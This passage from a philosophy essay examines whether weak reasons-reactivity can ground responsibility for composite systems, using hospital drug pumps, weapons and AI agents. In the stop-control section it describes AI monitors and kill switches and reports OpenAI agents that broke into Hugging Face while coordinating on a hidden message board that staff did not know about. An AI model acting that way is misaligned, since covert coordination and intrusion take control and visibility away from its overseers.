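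On Veluwenkamp's reading, this verdict is mistaken. Military advantage motivated the commander but didn't justify the attack, so the weapon responded to her motivating reasons but not to the normative ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's motive for the verdict is understandable, since it would be perverse if the commander could escape blame by choosing a weapon that can't comply with the law. But they don't need tracking to blame her. She understood what the weapon could do and was in a position to know that others would hold her accountable, which is all that tracing requires.

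Whether the arrangement is weakly reactive depends on what it includes. Suppose the enemy had already withdrawn and an attack would have gained nothing. The commander would presumably not have launched the weapon, for a sufficient but non-moral reason. That scenario makes the system weakly reactive if she is part of it. The scenario is irrelevant if the system is only the weapon after launch, since no launch occurs.

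### Reasons that come with a role

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* answers Veluwenkamp's worry by tying reasons to the role of the person who delegates a task. Its main example is the head of a research group who lets an AI agent answer her messages and arrange her meetings. The rule that unpublished work is confidential applies to her as a member of her institution, even if everyone perhaps has some reason to keep such work confidential. The duty to make time for students applies to her as their supervisor. When the agent acts on these reasons, it acts on hers, so tracking can help show that she is responsible.

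The proposal works well on a ward with clear roles. The nurse, the pharmacist and the supplier all have a reason to protect the patient, but the nurse's job is to call, the pharmacist's is to review the dose and the supplier's is to keep the software's drug table correct. The proposal also gives a plausible result for the commander. Her role as an officer includes obeying the laws of war, so the weapon served her purpose but did not respond to reasons that her role gave her.

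Roles don't remove the need for moral judgement. A lookout for a gang of burglars has duties too, but they don't justify helping the gang. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* connects the obligations of a role to the goods that an institution sustains. That would presumably rule out the gang, but someone still has to judge which institutions are worth sustaining. One person's roles can also conflict, as when an academic's student urgently needs help on the day a funder expects a report.

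The answer is also limited to cases where somebody has a suitable role. If nobody is in charge of the queue that passes refused doses to the next free nurse, nobody has a role-based reason to change it. There may still be a sufficient reason to do so, because the queue harms patients.

There can be a sufficient reason to change a pattern of decisions even when each decision is justified on its own. Over a week, the agent in the example declines many requests for meetings, each for a good local reason, such as a full diary. Most of the people it turns away are students, because students tend to ask at short notice, and the supervisor would reject this pattern if she saw it. Similarly, every antibiotic prescription on a ward might be justified while the ward's total use breeds resistant bacteria. A tester who examined one prescription at a time would miss the sufficient reason to change how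 the ward prescribes.

### When reasons favour no single action

Even a complete list of everyone's reasons may not show what to do. Kozlovski borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. If neither is better, it would still be strange to call them exactly equal in value, because then a slightly higher salary for lawyers would make law the better choice, and it need not. In such cases, which Kozlovski calls reasons underdetermination, the reasons make each option acceptable, but neither option is better and the two are not equally good.

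Kozlovski argues that such cases are common and that more information or computing power won't resolve them. If soldiers mutiny over unpaid wages and bad conditions, their commanding officer could negotiate or punish them, and has to weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Software could give each consideration a number and calculate an answer, but Kozlovski finds this absurd, because several responses are defensible and no calculation can identify a best one.

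Kozlovski criticises the scale of near and remote reasons because, if it gives each reason a score, it assumes a common unit of measurement that may not exist. This criticism is only partly fair, since Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that only the relative positions of reasons matter. One can tell that a law is more remote than an intention without measuring how much either matters. But then the scale doesn't show which reason is weightier, so it can't solve Kozlovski's problem.

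The problem directly affects tests of reactivity. Suppose a patient has a serious infection and weak kidneys. The full dose offers the best chance of a quick recovery but may leave the patient on dialysis. A gentler drug would spare the kidneys but would mean weeks of illness and some risk of losing a leg. A doctor could reasonably choose either, and the ward gives the full dose. When a tester reruns the case with a slightly worse kidney result, the ward gives the full dose again.

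The slightly worse result didn't make the gentler drug the better choice, so not switching to it wasn't a failure to react. When a system has no sufficient reason to change, the fact that it doesn't change is no evidence about its reactivity. There would be evidence against weak reactivity if the infection were mild, the lower dose were clearly better and the ward still gave the full one. One such result wouldn't prove that the ward lacks weak reactivity, since it might react in some other scenario, but a long series of them would make that hard to believe.

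In these cases, Schroeder's definition, taken strictly, implies that neither drug has sufficient reasons behind it, because neither set of reasons is at least as weighty as the other. That sounds wrong when a doctor could reasonably prescribe either. A slightly looser definition would count reasons as sufficient unless the reasons for an alternative outweigh them. Under that definition, if the ward switched to the gentler drug to protect the kidneys, rather than by tossing a coin, the switch would be evidence that the ward can react to reasons. Keeping to the full dose would still show nothing, because the ward had sufficient reason for that as well.

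A hospital can also make such a case more definite. Kozlovski discusses Ruth Chang's view that people who face a choice of this kind can create a new reason for one option by committing themselves to it. A hospital might commit itself to protecting patients' kidneys whenever either drug would be reasonable. There would then be sufficient reason to use the gentler drug, and a ward that gave the full dose would be failing to respond to that reason. The hospital's own decision helped make the reason sufficient, but this isn't circular, because the hospital made the decision beforehand and the ward can still act against it.

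### What a test can settle

Many disagreements about whether a system reacted to a sufficient reason are about facts. A tester can find out whether a pump stops because of a patient's kidney function or an unpaid bill by changing one and keeping the other the same. Interviews and computer logs can help show whether a nurse held back because of a blood test or because the screen froze. A committee's minutes may show whether anyone chose the kidney threshold and what they wanted it to prevent.

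Evidence about how a system behaves cannot show whether the danger to a patient's kidneys outweighs the danger of an infection, or whether a commander's purpose is among the reasons a weapon should respond to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people who accept the tracking condition may still disagree about whether a particular system meets it, because they disagree about which norms the system should follow. Two people might watch a pump stop because of an unpaid bill and agree about every cause, but disagree about whether the unpaid bill was a sufficient reason to deny a patient a drug.

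Weak reactivity is less vulnerable to disputes about what counts as a sufficient reason than stricter conditions are. It requires only one scenario, so a tester can choose a reason that nobody disputes, such as a patient's life-threatening allergy to the antibiotic. If the ward withholds the drug for that reason, it is weakly reactive, whatever anyone thinks about costs or borderline blood tests. Requiring the ward to react to barely sufficient reasons removes this advantage, because the result then depends on the borderline cases pharmacists are most likely to disagree about.

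## Whether reacting in one possible scenario is enough

A ward that would withhold an antibiotic because of a life-threatening allergy is weakly reactive. If the same ward harms a patient whose kidneys are failing, the patient's family could fairly ask why its reaction to allergies is relevant. Fischer and Ravizza would answer that reactivity is "all of a piece", so the ward's reaction to an allergy shows that it can react to other reasons too. The best-known challenge is Mele's case of the man too frightened to leave home for his daughter's wedding.

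### Fred and the fire

Mele calls the man Fred. His agoraphobia is so severe that he has not gone out for ten years, despite everything his family has said and offered. But he is even more afraid of raging fires, so if his house had caught fire that day, he would have left it and gone on to the wedding. As Fischer and Ravizza retell the case, the fire scenario has the same laws of nature as the actual one and Fred's decision comes about in the right sort of way, so his escape is hard to dismiss as blind panic.

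Fred's way of deciding is therefore weakly reactive, but Mele doubts that Fred is responsible for staying at home, since he did not bring the phobia on himself and only something as frightening as a fire would get him to leave. The same worry applies to most phobias and addictions, however extreme, because one can imagine some reason that would have got the person to act differently. A requirement of weak reactivity would then rule out hardly anyone as responsible.

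In their 2000 reply, Fischer and Ravizza accept that Fred is responsible but deny that this makes him blameworthy. On their account, a responsible person is a suitable candidate for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, but whether anyone should resent him is a separate question. They would not be inclined to blame Fred. They mainly want to distinguish Fred, who could overcome his very strong fear, from someone whose urge is irresistible and from someone whose brain a manipulator controls. They add that the drastic incentive Fred needs could help philosophers work out how much blame people deserve.

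This reply is consistent, but it makes "responsible" a weaker verdict than most people expect. Fred's daughter presumably wants to know whether to hold his absence against him, but she can learn from the theory only that he is the kind of person people can hold things against.

The reply is also less attractive for a hospital, even if a hospital can be a responsible agent. Suppose its pumps stop only for the gravest reasons. People sympathise with Fred because he didn't choose his phobia, but somebody usually chose which alarms can stop a pump. If a person is responsible for acquiring a phobia, Fischer and Ravizza instead trace responsibility back to the earlier conduct. That may be unusual for people with phobias, but hospitals are commonly responsible for the limits on what their pumps respond to.

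Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also use an agoraphobe, but as an example of someone whose way of deciding is not responsive enough. Their man stays indoors when he could save a person in the street without serious risk to himself. He accepts that he has good reason to help, but his phobia makes it extremely difficult. By the standard of the 2000 reply, he is responsible for staying in despite this difficulty if he would run out of a burning house. The example fits the stricter version of the theory that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adopt.

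### Why one reaction might show a general capacity

Fischer and Ravizza's verdict on Fred depends on the premise that reactivity is all of a piece, which they apply to him directly.

The premise is most plausible as a claim about what happens after a person has recognised a reason. The person then has to decide and move, which seems much the same whatever the reason is about. Fred would leave through the same front door for the fire and for the wedding. If he can leave for one reason, it seems odd to say that he lacks the capacity to leave for the other.

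The obvious weakness is that reasons also differ in how strongly they move people. The fact that three adults can push a door open doesn't show that a child can. Fischer and Ravizza would say that Fred's case is one of difficulty rather than inability, but the fire example shows this only if the premise is already true.

In 2006, Fischer called Fred a good challenge and admitted that he was not sure what to say about such cases. He was willing to accept Mele's suggestion of a stronger reactivity condition, which people as ill as Fred would not meet. He imagined "spheres of responsiveness", where reacting only to reasons in the outer spheres might not be enough for responsibility. He did not say where the borders lie, and thought they might be hard to locate. He kept the premise, which he thought consistent with this change, but Todd and Tognazzini report that he has also argued that the fundamentals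 of the theory could be preserved without it.

A different objection is that reactivity has parts. Ramirez (2015), in *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath*, argues that psychopaths' behaviour suggests that people recognise reasons through at least two sub-systems and react to them through at least two as well. If so, one sub-system for reacting might work while another did not, and a reaction produced by the first would be poor evidence about the second.

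The step from recognition to reaction is questionable, because people learn of some dangers by hearing and others by sight, yet could have a single way of acting on both. Ramirez also argues that Fischer and Ravizza's attempts to answer such concerns rely on internalism about reasons, roughly the view that a person's reasons depend on their motivation, although Fischer and Ravizza want their theory to be neutral about internalism.

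Ramirez concludes that a theory like theirs must explain how separate systems of receptivity and reactivity make up a single mechanism. It is hard to establish whether a human mind has such divisions, but a diagram of a hospital's systems shows them.

### Three reasons and one pump

Suppose a nurse on a ward at night starts each patient's drug pump and moves on to the next patient. Any of three facts could be a sufficient reason to withhold a dose: someone typed in ten times the intended amount, the patient is allergic to the drug, or the patient's kidneys are failing. The pump has a built-in limit on the dose. The dosing software checks each order against the patient's allergy record and latest blood test. It blocks the order if it finds an allergy, but if it finds kidney failure, it sends an alert to the hospital pharmacy, which is closed until morning.

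| Reason to withhold the dose | Pump's built-in limit | Software's block on the order | Alert to the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose | Stops the pump | No effect | No effect |
| Allergy | No effect | Keeps the pump from starting | No effect |
| Kidney failure | No effect | No effect | Nobody reads it until the patient has had the dose |

This system can react to an overdose and to an allergy, so it is weakly reactive. If a system that can react to one reason could react to any, this one could also react to kidney failure. But it can't unless somebody connects the alert to the pump, opens the pharmacy at night or shows the nurse the blood results. Any of these would change the system, which the definition holds fixed.

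A defender of the premise could say that the system has failed to recognise the reason, and that Fischer and Ravizza never claimed that whatever can recognise one reason can recognise any other. This is right if only people can recognise reasons, because nobody has seen the blood test. But then nobody has recognised the allergy either, and the system would lose its credit for blocking that order. If comparing an order with the allergy record counts as recognition, so does comparing it with the blood test. The system has then recognised the kidney failure, but the part that recognised it isn't connected to any part that could stop the dose.

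One could also divide the system into three mechanisms that share a pump. The allergy block is then weakly reactive and the kidney alert is not, which seems the right result for the patient with failing kidneys. But the same order, software and pump produced the dose, whichever safeguard was supposed to catch the problem. The kidney alert counts as the relevant mechanism only because kidney failure turned out to be what mattered. A tester would therefore need to know the relevant reason before deciding what to test, and a single reaction would no longer show anything general.

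Todd and Tognazzini discuss a more modest idea about recognition, which they call "part of a piece". Someone who can recognise one reason of a certain type, on this view, can recognise any other of that type. Suppose a friend admits that he should not have broken a promise to Jim, but claims he can't see what was wrong with breaking one to Jill. Most people would conclude that he is being obstinate, or that he was mistaken or lying about Jim.

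A similar claim about reactivity would suit the ward better than the original premise. If the software blocks penicillin for one allergic patient, it will probably do so for the next. But the types of reason depend on how someone designed the database. A doctor may have described a patient's reaction to penicillin in the general notes instead of choosing the drug from the allergy menu. A person would see the same reason in both records, but the software blocks penicillin only for patients whose doctor used the menu.

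### A stop control for every reason

The best way to defend the premise is to give someone a stop button. If a nurse can halt the pump for any reason, the table gains a column that could apply to every row, because the same button works whether the problem is an allergy or the patient's kidneys. The system's capacity to stop would then be about as general as hers, so if the premise is true of people, it would be roughly true of this system too.

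AI companies have built controls of this kind for systems much larger than a ward. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the jobs the company's models run on its research computers, including training, evaluation and data processing. The system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the output if it goes down itself.

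OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of 18 November 2026, gives the same 35-second figure and describes a narrower safeguard. Training takes place without internet access, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Like the ward's allergy block, this automatic stop connects one kind of reason to one response. People can use the central control, like the nurse's button, for reasons that nobody listed in advance.

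A stop control, however, lets people react to many different reasons only by stopping. Weak reactivity concerns doing *otherwise*, and stopping is one way among many to do that. A patient whose infection suddenly worsens may need a larger dose, and a patient whose blood pressure depends on a drug may die if the pump stops. In both cases the nurse has a sufficient reason to change what the pump is doing, but pressing the stop button would be useless or dangerous. Stop controls are most convincing as a general capacity where doing nothing is safe, which is probably true of most AI research jobs.

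Even where stopping is the right response, the control must work in time. In 35 seconds, a one-hour infusion delivers about 1 per cent of the dose, but a half-minute injection is over. A car at 120 km/h covers more than a kilometre in that time, and in the Tempe crash the software identified the emergency just over a second before the impact. Whether 35 seconds is fast enough for an AI system depends on what the system can do in the meantime. It is fast enough to interrupt a training job that would have run for weeks, but it may be too slow to keep a model from sending a password to a stranger.

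The 35 seconds also start only when someone decides to intervene. Before that, a person or a monitor has to detect a problem, and someone may have to check whether it is real. These steps will often take much longer than the halt itself.

Limits on authority can also narrow a general control. Suppose the hospital lets nurses stop a pump for an overdose on their own, but requires a doctor's approval in every other case. The button would work just as well for a patient with failing kidneys, but at night the dose may finish before the doctor answers the phone. Even without this rule, a nurse who expects a reprimand for every unnecessary stop may delay as long.

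Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person present is not enough for control. Someone may be able to influence some parts of a process but lack the information or options to influence the parts that matter more morally. They cite an operator whose task is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. She does not widen the range of things the system responds to, because she responds only to whatever switches on the light.

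The hardest requirement to meet is that the operator learn of the reason. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the agents had been working together for months, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees did not know existed. Until employees learned of the board, they could not have used a stop control in response to it, however fast the control was. OpenAI said it had closely monitored only its highest-risk work, and that its expanded monitoring automatically escalates possible problems.

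Fischer and Ravizza could accept much of this. An operator who never learns of a reason has failed to recognise it, and their theory separately requires a regular pattern of recognition. On this defence, the nurse's button does make the ward's reactivity general, and the remaining gaps are in receptivity, which they never assumed to be general.

But the defence works better for a person than for a ward. If Fred sees why he should go to the wedding, he is also the one who would have to go. On the ward, the software can detect kidney failure while the nurse controls the stop button, and each may do its part perfectly. If the software's detection counts as the system's recognition, the system recognises the reason and has a general power to stop, yet it still can't stop for that reason. If only the nurse's recognition counts, the theory locates the failure in receptivity, but only by adopting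 the view that a human acts through the system. Either way, the practical remedy is to send the alert to the nurse.

### A control that people use only in extremes

Suppose the nurse learns of every problem and may stop the pump whenever she likes, but she has only ever done so when a patient's heart stopped. This case looks much like Fred and his fire. She would stop the pump in at least one scenario, and the button would work just as well if her reason were less serious. According to Fischer and Ravizza's premise, she can therefore react to the less serious reason too.

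Whether the resemblance matters depends on why she uses the button so rarely. The ward's other safeguards may deal with lesser problems before they reach her. In that case she isn't like Fred, who had a good reason to go out and stayed in. But if patients with failing kidneys regularly receive the standard dose while she watches, because restarting a pump takes twenty minutes of paperwork, then the paperwork keeps her from pressing the button roughly as the phobia keeps Fred indoors. She has pressed the button the same number of times in both cases, so a tester has to check what she did when she had sufficient reason to press it.

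Large stops after serious incidents are weak evidence for the same reason. OpenAI paused some of its AI training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. The pause is good evidence that the company can stop valuable work when it has a very strong reason, but much weaker evidence that it would stop for a reason that was only just sufficient.

Less disruptive controls provide better evidence of reactivity. For models that work on long tasks, OpenAI describes a monitor that checks the whole session for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. Since a mistaken pause does little harm, the monitor can respond to moderate reasons as well as serious ones. But if the user continues out of habit, the pause has only delayed the outcome, and the system as a whole has not reacted.

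### Four stricter tests

Philosophers have proposed several replacements for the single-scenario test. Most were trying to judge individuals like Fred correctly. For a composite system, a good replacement should also show that the ward has no route for kidney failure.

McKenna wants a stronger reactivity requirement, though it can still be weaker than the one for receptivity. Coates and Swenson describe the proposal as requiring that the agent react in more than one scenario. McKenna acknowledges, crediting Mele, that it is hard to specify how much weaker the reactivity requirement should be than the receptivity requirement.

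For the ward, the variety of scenarios matters more than the number. The ward could pass tests with a hundred different allergies, all through the same block, and still have no way to react to kidney failure. McKenna compares part of his argument to the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji's suggestion that one could assess the same reason against different background beliefs. A hospital could similarly keep the kidney failure fixed and vary the drug, the nurse or the other warnings on the screen. This would show that the ward has no way to react to kidney failure, but only because someone had chosen to include that condition in the tests.

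Coates and Swenson measure how reactive an agent is by how little the actual circumstances would have to change for the agent to react to a sufficient reason. In their example, Marcia and Thomas each promise to meet a friend at the airport but stay at home, Marcia because she is depressed and Thomas because he wants to watch a favourite film. Both would leave home to escape a fire or to win $1 million. But Thomas would also have gone to the airport if the television had been slightly less entertaining, while Marcia would have stayed at home in a wide range of circumstances, so Thomas is more reactive and more to blame.

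This test handles the rarely used stop control well. If only a cardiac arrest would make the nurse press the button, the nearest scenario in which she reacts is remote, and the system gets a low score. The test does badly with separate routes, because the nearest scenario may involve a different reason from the one that mattered. The ward would have withheld the dose if one entry in the patient's allergy record had been different. Because that change is so small, the ward appears highly reactive on the night it harms a patient whose kidneys are failing. This may not matter much for Marcia, whose depression affects nearly everything she does, but a missing connection in a hospital can affect one reason and no others.

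Another proposal is to check whether a mechanism actually responds to reasons sufficiently often over a period of time, instead of considering other possible scenarios. This suits hospitals, which log every order and dose, and it gives little weight to a one-off change caused by noise. Its main weakness is that a combined record can hide a failure to respond to one kind of reason. Suppose that in one year the ward faced 500 overdoses and allergies and 10 cases of kidney failure, and withheld the dose in all 500 of the former but none of the latter. It would have responded to sufficient reasons 98 per cent of the time. A log also doesn't show how the mechanism would respond to reasons that have not yet come up, and a year's log may cover several versions of the software, which are arguably different mechanisms.

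Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require an automated system to track the relevant human moral reasons on "a sufficient number of occasions". The same 98 per cent could seem sufficient, so the phrase alone doesn't solve the problem. But they also tell designers to first identify the relevant people, the relevant reasons and the level of responsiveness that the setting requires. A hospital that followed this advice would list kidney failure before building anything, and could set a separate standard for it. This is the most useful of the four tests for composite systems because designers have to make that list first.

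These comparisons suggest a smaller change to weak reactivity itself. Todd and Tognazzini proposed that a mechanism should be able to recognise the reason that was actually present. A matching requirement for reactivity would be that, in at least one scenario, that same reason is present and the same kind of system does otherwise because of it. For people, Fischer and Ravizza's premise would make this requirement unnecessary. The requirement is needed for the ward, because reacting to an allergy is no evidence that the ward has a route for reacting to kidney failure. Waller's stricter condition would not meet this need, since it concerns how strong a reason is rather than what the reason is.

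If the standard dose was right that night, there was no sufficient reason to withhold it, and the added requirement does not apply. A tester then has to go through the reasons likely to arise on the ward, one at a time.

A system can still meet the requirement by reacting in only one scenario, so part of Mele's objection stands. The ward whose one good pharmacist works one night a month would pass. Coates and Swenson's measure is more useful here, provided the tester applies it to kidney failure alone. The tester would find that this ward could have reacted that night only if the rota had been different, whereas a ward that sends its alerts to the nurse might have reacted if the nurse had just looked up a minute earlier.

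## Whether random variation can satisfy the condition

A ward can also withhold a dose for no reason. Suppose a worn valve stops an infusion pump from starting 2 per cent of the time, whoever the patient is. Eventually the valve will stick for a patient with failing kidneys, whom the dose would have harmed. If weak reactivity required only a possible scenario in which there is sufficient reason to do otherwise and the same kind of system does otherwise, this pump would be weakly reactive.

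If random variation counted, almost every other system would also meet the condition, because anything that sometimes errs at random could err in the presence of any reason. An error rate of one in a billion would be enough, since the scenario only has to be possible, not likely. A defect could also make a system meet the condition. A pump that always delivered the dose would not meet it, but the same pump would if its valve began to stick.

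### Why a random error is not a reaction

The full definition excludes the sticking valve because it requires the system to do otherwise *for that reason*, a clause Todd and Tognazzini call crucial. Requiring only that the system recognise the reason would not exclude such accidents. The dosing software might detect the kidney failure and send an alert to the closed pharmacy just as the valve sticks. If software can recognise reasons, the system has then recognised this one and withheld the dose, but the alert did not stop the pump.

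Fischer similarly distinguishes an agent's ability to do otherwise from "the mere possibility that something different should occur", perhaps by accident or through a random process. He was answering philosophers who think that responsibility requires alternatives and who look for them in Frankfurt's examples, where the person might at least have blushed involuntarily. Fischer compares getting responsibility out of such slight alternatives to getting gold from straw. His point also applies to weak reactivity, though he was not discussing it there. In the sticking valve scenario, the pump might not run, but that possibility is no evidence that the ward has any capacity to respond to kidney failure.

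Kozlovski applies the contrast to automated systems. On the technical side, a system responds appropriately to reasons when it bases its decisions on relevant reasons it has identified, "rather than random or arbitrary processes".

### Measuring the difference a reason makes

A tester who sees one idle pump can't tell whether the valve stuck or the system reacted. A simple measure helps over many cases. It takes the chance that the system does otherwise when someone introduces the reason, and subtracts the chance that it does otherwise when the reason is absent, with everything else the same:

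difference = P(dose withheld, with kidney failure) − P(dose withheld, without kidney failure)

On the ward, a tester could send the same order through the system hundreds of times, keeping the drug, staff and software the same and changing only the kidney result in a test patient's record. The three pumps below illustrate possible results of such a test.

| Pump | Withholds the dose with kidney failure | Withholds the dose without it | Difference |
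|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 2% | 0 points |
| Second | 97% | 2% | 95 points |
| Third | 5% | 2% | 3 points |

The first pump's results look like noise, meaning variation that doesn't depend on the reasons present. The second pump's results are consistent with a working safeguard. The third pump's results are harder to judge. A gap of three points could easily be chance in a small test, and even if it is real, the pump still gives the drug to 95 out of 100 patients whom the drug could harm.

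The tester needs both rates. A pump that withheld 97 per cent of doses from patients with failing kidneys would look excellent to a tester who didn't know that it also withheld 95 per cent of doses from everyone else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest setting a threshold of reliability for systems that work with probabilities. A hospital that does this should therefore set one threshold for missed dangers and another for false alarms.

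### How many of the withheld doses were due to the reason

Suppose the third pump is used on 1,000 patients with failing kidneys and withholds 50 doses. It would have withheld about 20 if the same patients' kidneys had been healthy. Assume that those 20 are among the 50. The kidney failure then made the difference in the other 30 cases, which is 60 per cent of the withheld doses.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls this figure the probability of necessity, meaning the probability that an effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. Tian and Pearl (2013) prove in *Probabilities of Causation* that, if two assumptions hold, it equals the difference between the two rates divided by the higher one, here (5 − 2) / 5.

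First, nothing else must distort the comparison. If patients with failing kidneys were mostly on an old ward with worn pumps, hospital records would show more withheld doses for them even if no pump responded to kidney results. A tester avoids this problem by setting the kidney result independently of everything else.

The second assumption, called monotonicity, is that kidney failure never causes the pump to give a dose it would otherwise have withheld. This would be false if, for example, every kidney alert made the pump restart and restarting sometimes freed a stuck valve. Some patients would then get the drug *because* their kidneys were failing, so the 20 doses that the pump would have withheld anyway would not all be among the 50. Without monotonicity, the true figure could be anything from 60 to 100 per cent.

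Tian and Pearl point out that courts have often assigned legal responsibility when an exposure more than doubles the risk of a harm. When the risk more than doubles and nothing distorts the comparison, the probability of necessity is above one half. Kidney failure makes the third pump two and a half times as likely to withhold a dose, so a dose withheld from a patient with kidney failure was more likely than not withheld because of it, though the figures can't be used to tell which doses were withheld for that reason.

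The calculation also assumes that hidden facts, such as the exact state of the valve, determine what the pump would do in each case. Watson and Beckers (2026) study cases without this assumption in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*. If the pump is truly random, with no hidden factors, then what it would have done for a patient with healthy kidneys is a new random draw. The pump withholds 2 per cent of doses from such patients, so the probability that it would have run is 98 per cent.

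This figure is the same for all three pumps, including the first, which kidney failure doesn't affect. The first pump would probably have run if the patient's kidneys had been healthy, but only because it would probably have run on any second try. So when a system is truly random, the fact that it would have done otherwise without the reason is poor evidence that it reacted to the reason.

Subtracting the two rates avoids the problem. On Watson and Beckers' approach, the chance that the first pump would withhold the dose with kidney failure but not without it is 0.02 × 0.98, or just under 2 per cent. The chance of the reverse is the same, so the two cancel out. For a worn valve, the 60 per cent figure is more sensible because the valve's condition is a hidden factor.

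### The right result by the wrong route

A ward can also correctly withhold a dose by luck. Suppose a faulty sensor reports kidney failure at random in 2 per cent of patients, and the software withholds the drug from those patients. One of them does have kidney failure. The report is true and the pump stops because of it, but the sensor would have reported the same thing if the patient had been healthy. The system is right only as the television viewer was right about Federer after watching the previous year's final.

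Kozlovski mentions a similar case in a footnote. Hiring software recommends rejecting an applicant called April because of her skin colour, and it later emerges that she had forged her diploma. There was a legitimate reason to reject her, but the software would have rejected her even if her diploma had been genuine. In both cases the measure gives the right answer, because the relevant reason makes no difference to the result.

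The sensor could instead have a different fault. When kidneys fail, waste builds up in the blood. If this waste coats the sensor, the sensor sends a meaningless code, which the software happens to read as "kidney failure". With this fault, the pump withholds the dose from 97 per cent of patients with failing kidneys and 2 per cent of others. These rates are the same as the second pump's, but the system seems to have reached them by accident.

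The philosopher Donald Davidson described a human version of this problem in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. It occurs to him that he could loosen his grip, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His wish gave him a reason to let go, and it caused him to let go, but he didn't let go *for* that reason. When a reason causes behaviour in the wrong way like this, philosophers call it a deviant causal chain. Davidson doubted that anyone could specify in general what the right way is.

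One common answer is that the behaviour must be sensitive to the details of the reason. A man who lets go on purpose would wait for a better moment if a ledge came into view, but a trembling hand would open anyway. To check for this sensitivity on a ward, a tester can order a drug that the liver clears for a patient with failing kidneys. Failing kidneys are no reason to withhold that drug, but the coated sensor would still stop it.

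This test is useful but not conclusive. A cautious pharmacist might install a crude block that stops every drug when a kidney result is low. The block would fail the test, just as the coated sensor does, even though the pharmacist installed it to protect patients' kidneys.

### Acting for a reason without intentions

The climber's case goes wrong because his intentions didn't guide his hand. A pump has no intentions, so "for that reason" has to mean something else when no person on the ward notices the condition of the patient's kidneys. There are at least three ways to understand the phrase.

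The simplest is **causal dependence**. The system withholds the dose for a reason if the reason's presence made the difference. Engineers can test this without asking about anyone's purposes, so it appeals to people who hold that the whole system's output is the action. However, it also counts the case of the coated sensor as a reaction, along with the software crash that happens whenever a kidney result arrives in a bad format.

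A second account requires **designed function**, meaning that the part that stops the pump must be there because it stops the pump for reasons of this kind. A dosing threshold qualifies, but a coated sensor doesn't. Software that learns from examples is a harder case, because its engineers may never have written a rule about kidneys. If the behaviour survived training because it led to good decisions about weak kidneys, training could still have given it a function, roughly as natural selection gave the heart the function of pumping blood. But training can also reward reliance on a substitute cue, as when the classifier of wolves and huskies learned to detect snow.

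On the strictest account, a human must have treated the danger to the kidneys as a reason against the dose, either that night or when designing the safeguard. This account fits the view that a human acts through the system, and it uses "reason" in its ordinary sense.

| What stops the pump for a patient with failing kidneys | Causal dependence | Designed function | A human's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
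| A valve that sticks at random | No reaction | No reaction | No reaction |
| A sensor that fails when waste coats it | Reaction | No reaction | No reaction |
| A threshold that a pharmacist set | Reaction | Reaction | Reaction, in advance |
| A response to weak kidneys that software learned and nobody knows about | Reaction | Reaction, if training favoured it for that purpose | No reaction |

All three accounts exclude the sticking valve, so a defender of weak reactivity can answer the worry about random errors without choosing between them. The choice does matter for lucky faults and learned behaviour. Designed function seems the best fit for a system, because causal dependence counts too many faults as reactions to reasons, and requiring a human's reasoning assumes from the start that only people can react. But a designed function isn't enough without causal dependence. For example, the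 alert to the pharmacy is designed to protect patients with failing kidneys, but it doesn't protect them at night.

A fault can later acquire a function. If engineers discover that the coated sensor protects patients and leave it in place for that purpose, the next time the sensor stops a dose, that can count as a reaction, even though nothing in the pump has changed. The supplier's default also stayed the same when the hospital examined it and decided to keep it.

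### Randomness that someone chose

Random behaviour can have good reasons behind it. Suppose a pharmacist can't check every order at night and audits 3 per cent of them, chosen by lot. Random selection may catch mistakes that nobody thought to look for, and doctors can't predict which orders the pharmacist will check. The pharmacist cancels the dose whenever an audited patient's kidneys are failing. The worn valve still sticks 2 per cent of the time, so the ward withholds about 5 per cent of doses from patients with failing kidneys and 2 per cent from everyone else.

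These are the third pump's figures. On this ward, each cancellation by the pharmacist is a reaction on every account, because the pharmacist reads the blood test and stops the drug for that reason. Chance determines only which orders the pharmacist reads. The ward is therefore weakly reactive to kidney failure, though it reacts far too rarely to be safe. The same figures could come from a loose wire that makes a kidney alert trip the pump 3 per cent of the time. On the second and third accounts, those trips would not be reactions. A tester can't distinguish the two cases from the rates alone, and has to find out how the ward works.

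If two patients need the last dialysis machine equally badly, the hospital might draw lots. Fairness explains why the hospital held a draw, though neither patient's situation explains who won. Kozlovski accepts random selection in such cases, holding that a rational agent ought to choose at random between equally good options. The contrast between reasons and random processes therefore can't rule out all use of chance, since there can be reasons to use it.

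A tester can distinguish a deliberate lottery from noise by changing the reasons for holding the lottery. If one patient becomes much sicker, a hospital that responds to reasons will stop drawing lots and give that patient the machine, whereas a faulty allocation program would go on picking at random. The tester can't learn from this which patient would have won the original draw, but doesn't need to, because there was no sufficient reason to prefer either.

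Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is accountable for the result, but that doesn't make the coin responsive. If a commander tosses a coin to decide whether to attack, the presence of children at the target doesn't affect how the coin lands. The commander's way of deciding might still be reactive as a whole, if news of the children would have led the commander to abandon the toss.

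### How much language models vary

Noise is a practical problem for hospitals and others that use language models, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the most probable token, so it should give the same answer whenever it is asked the same question.

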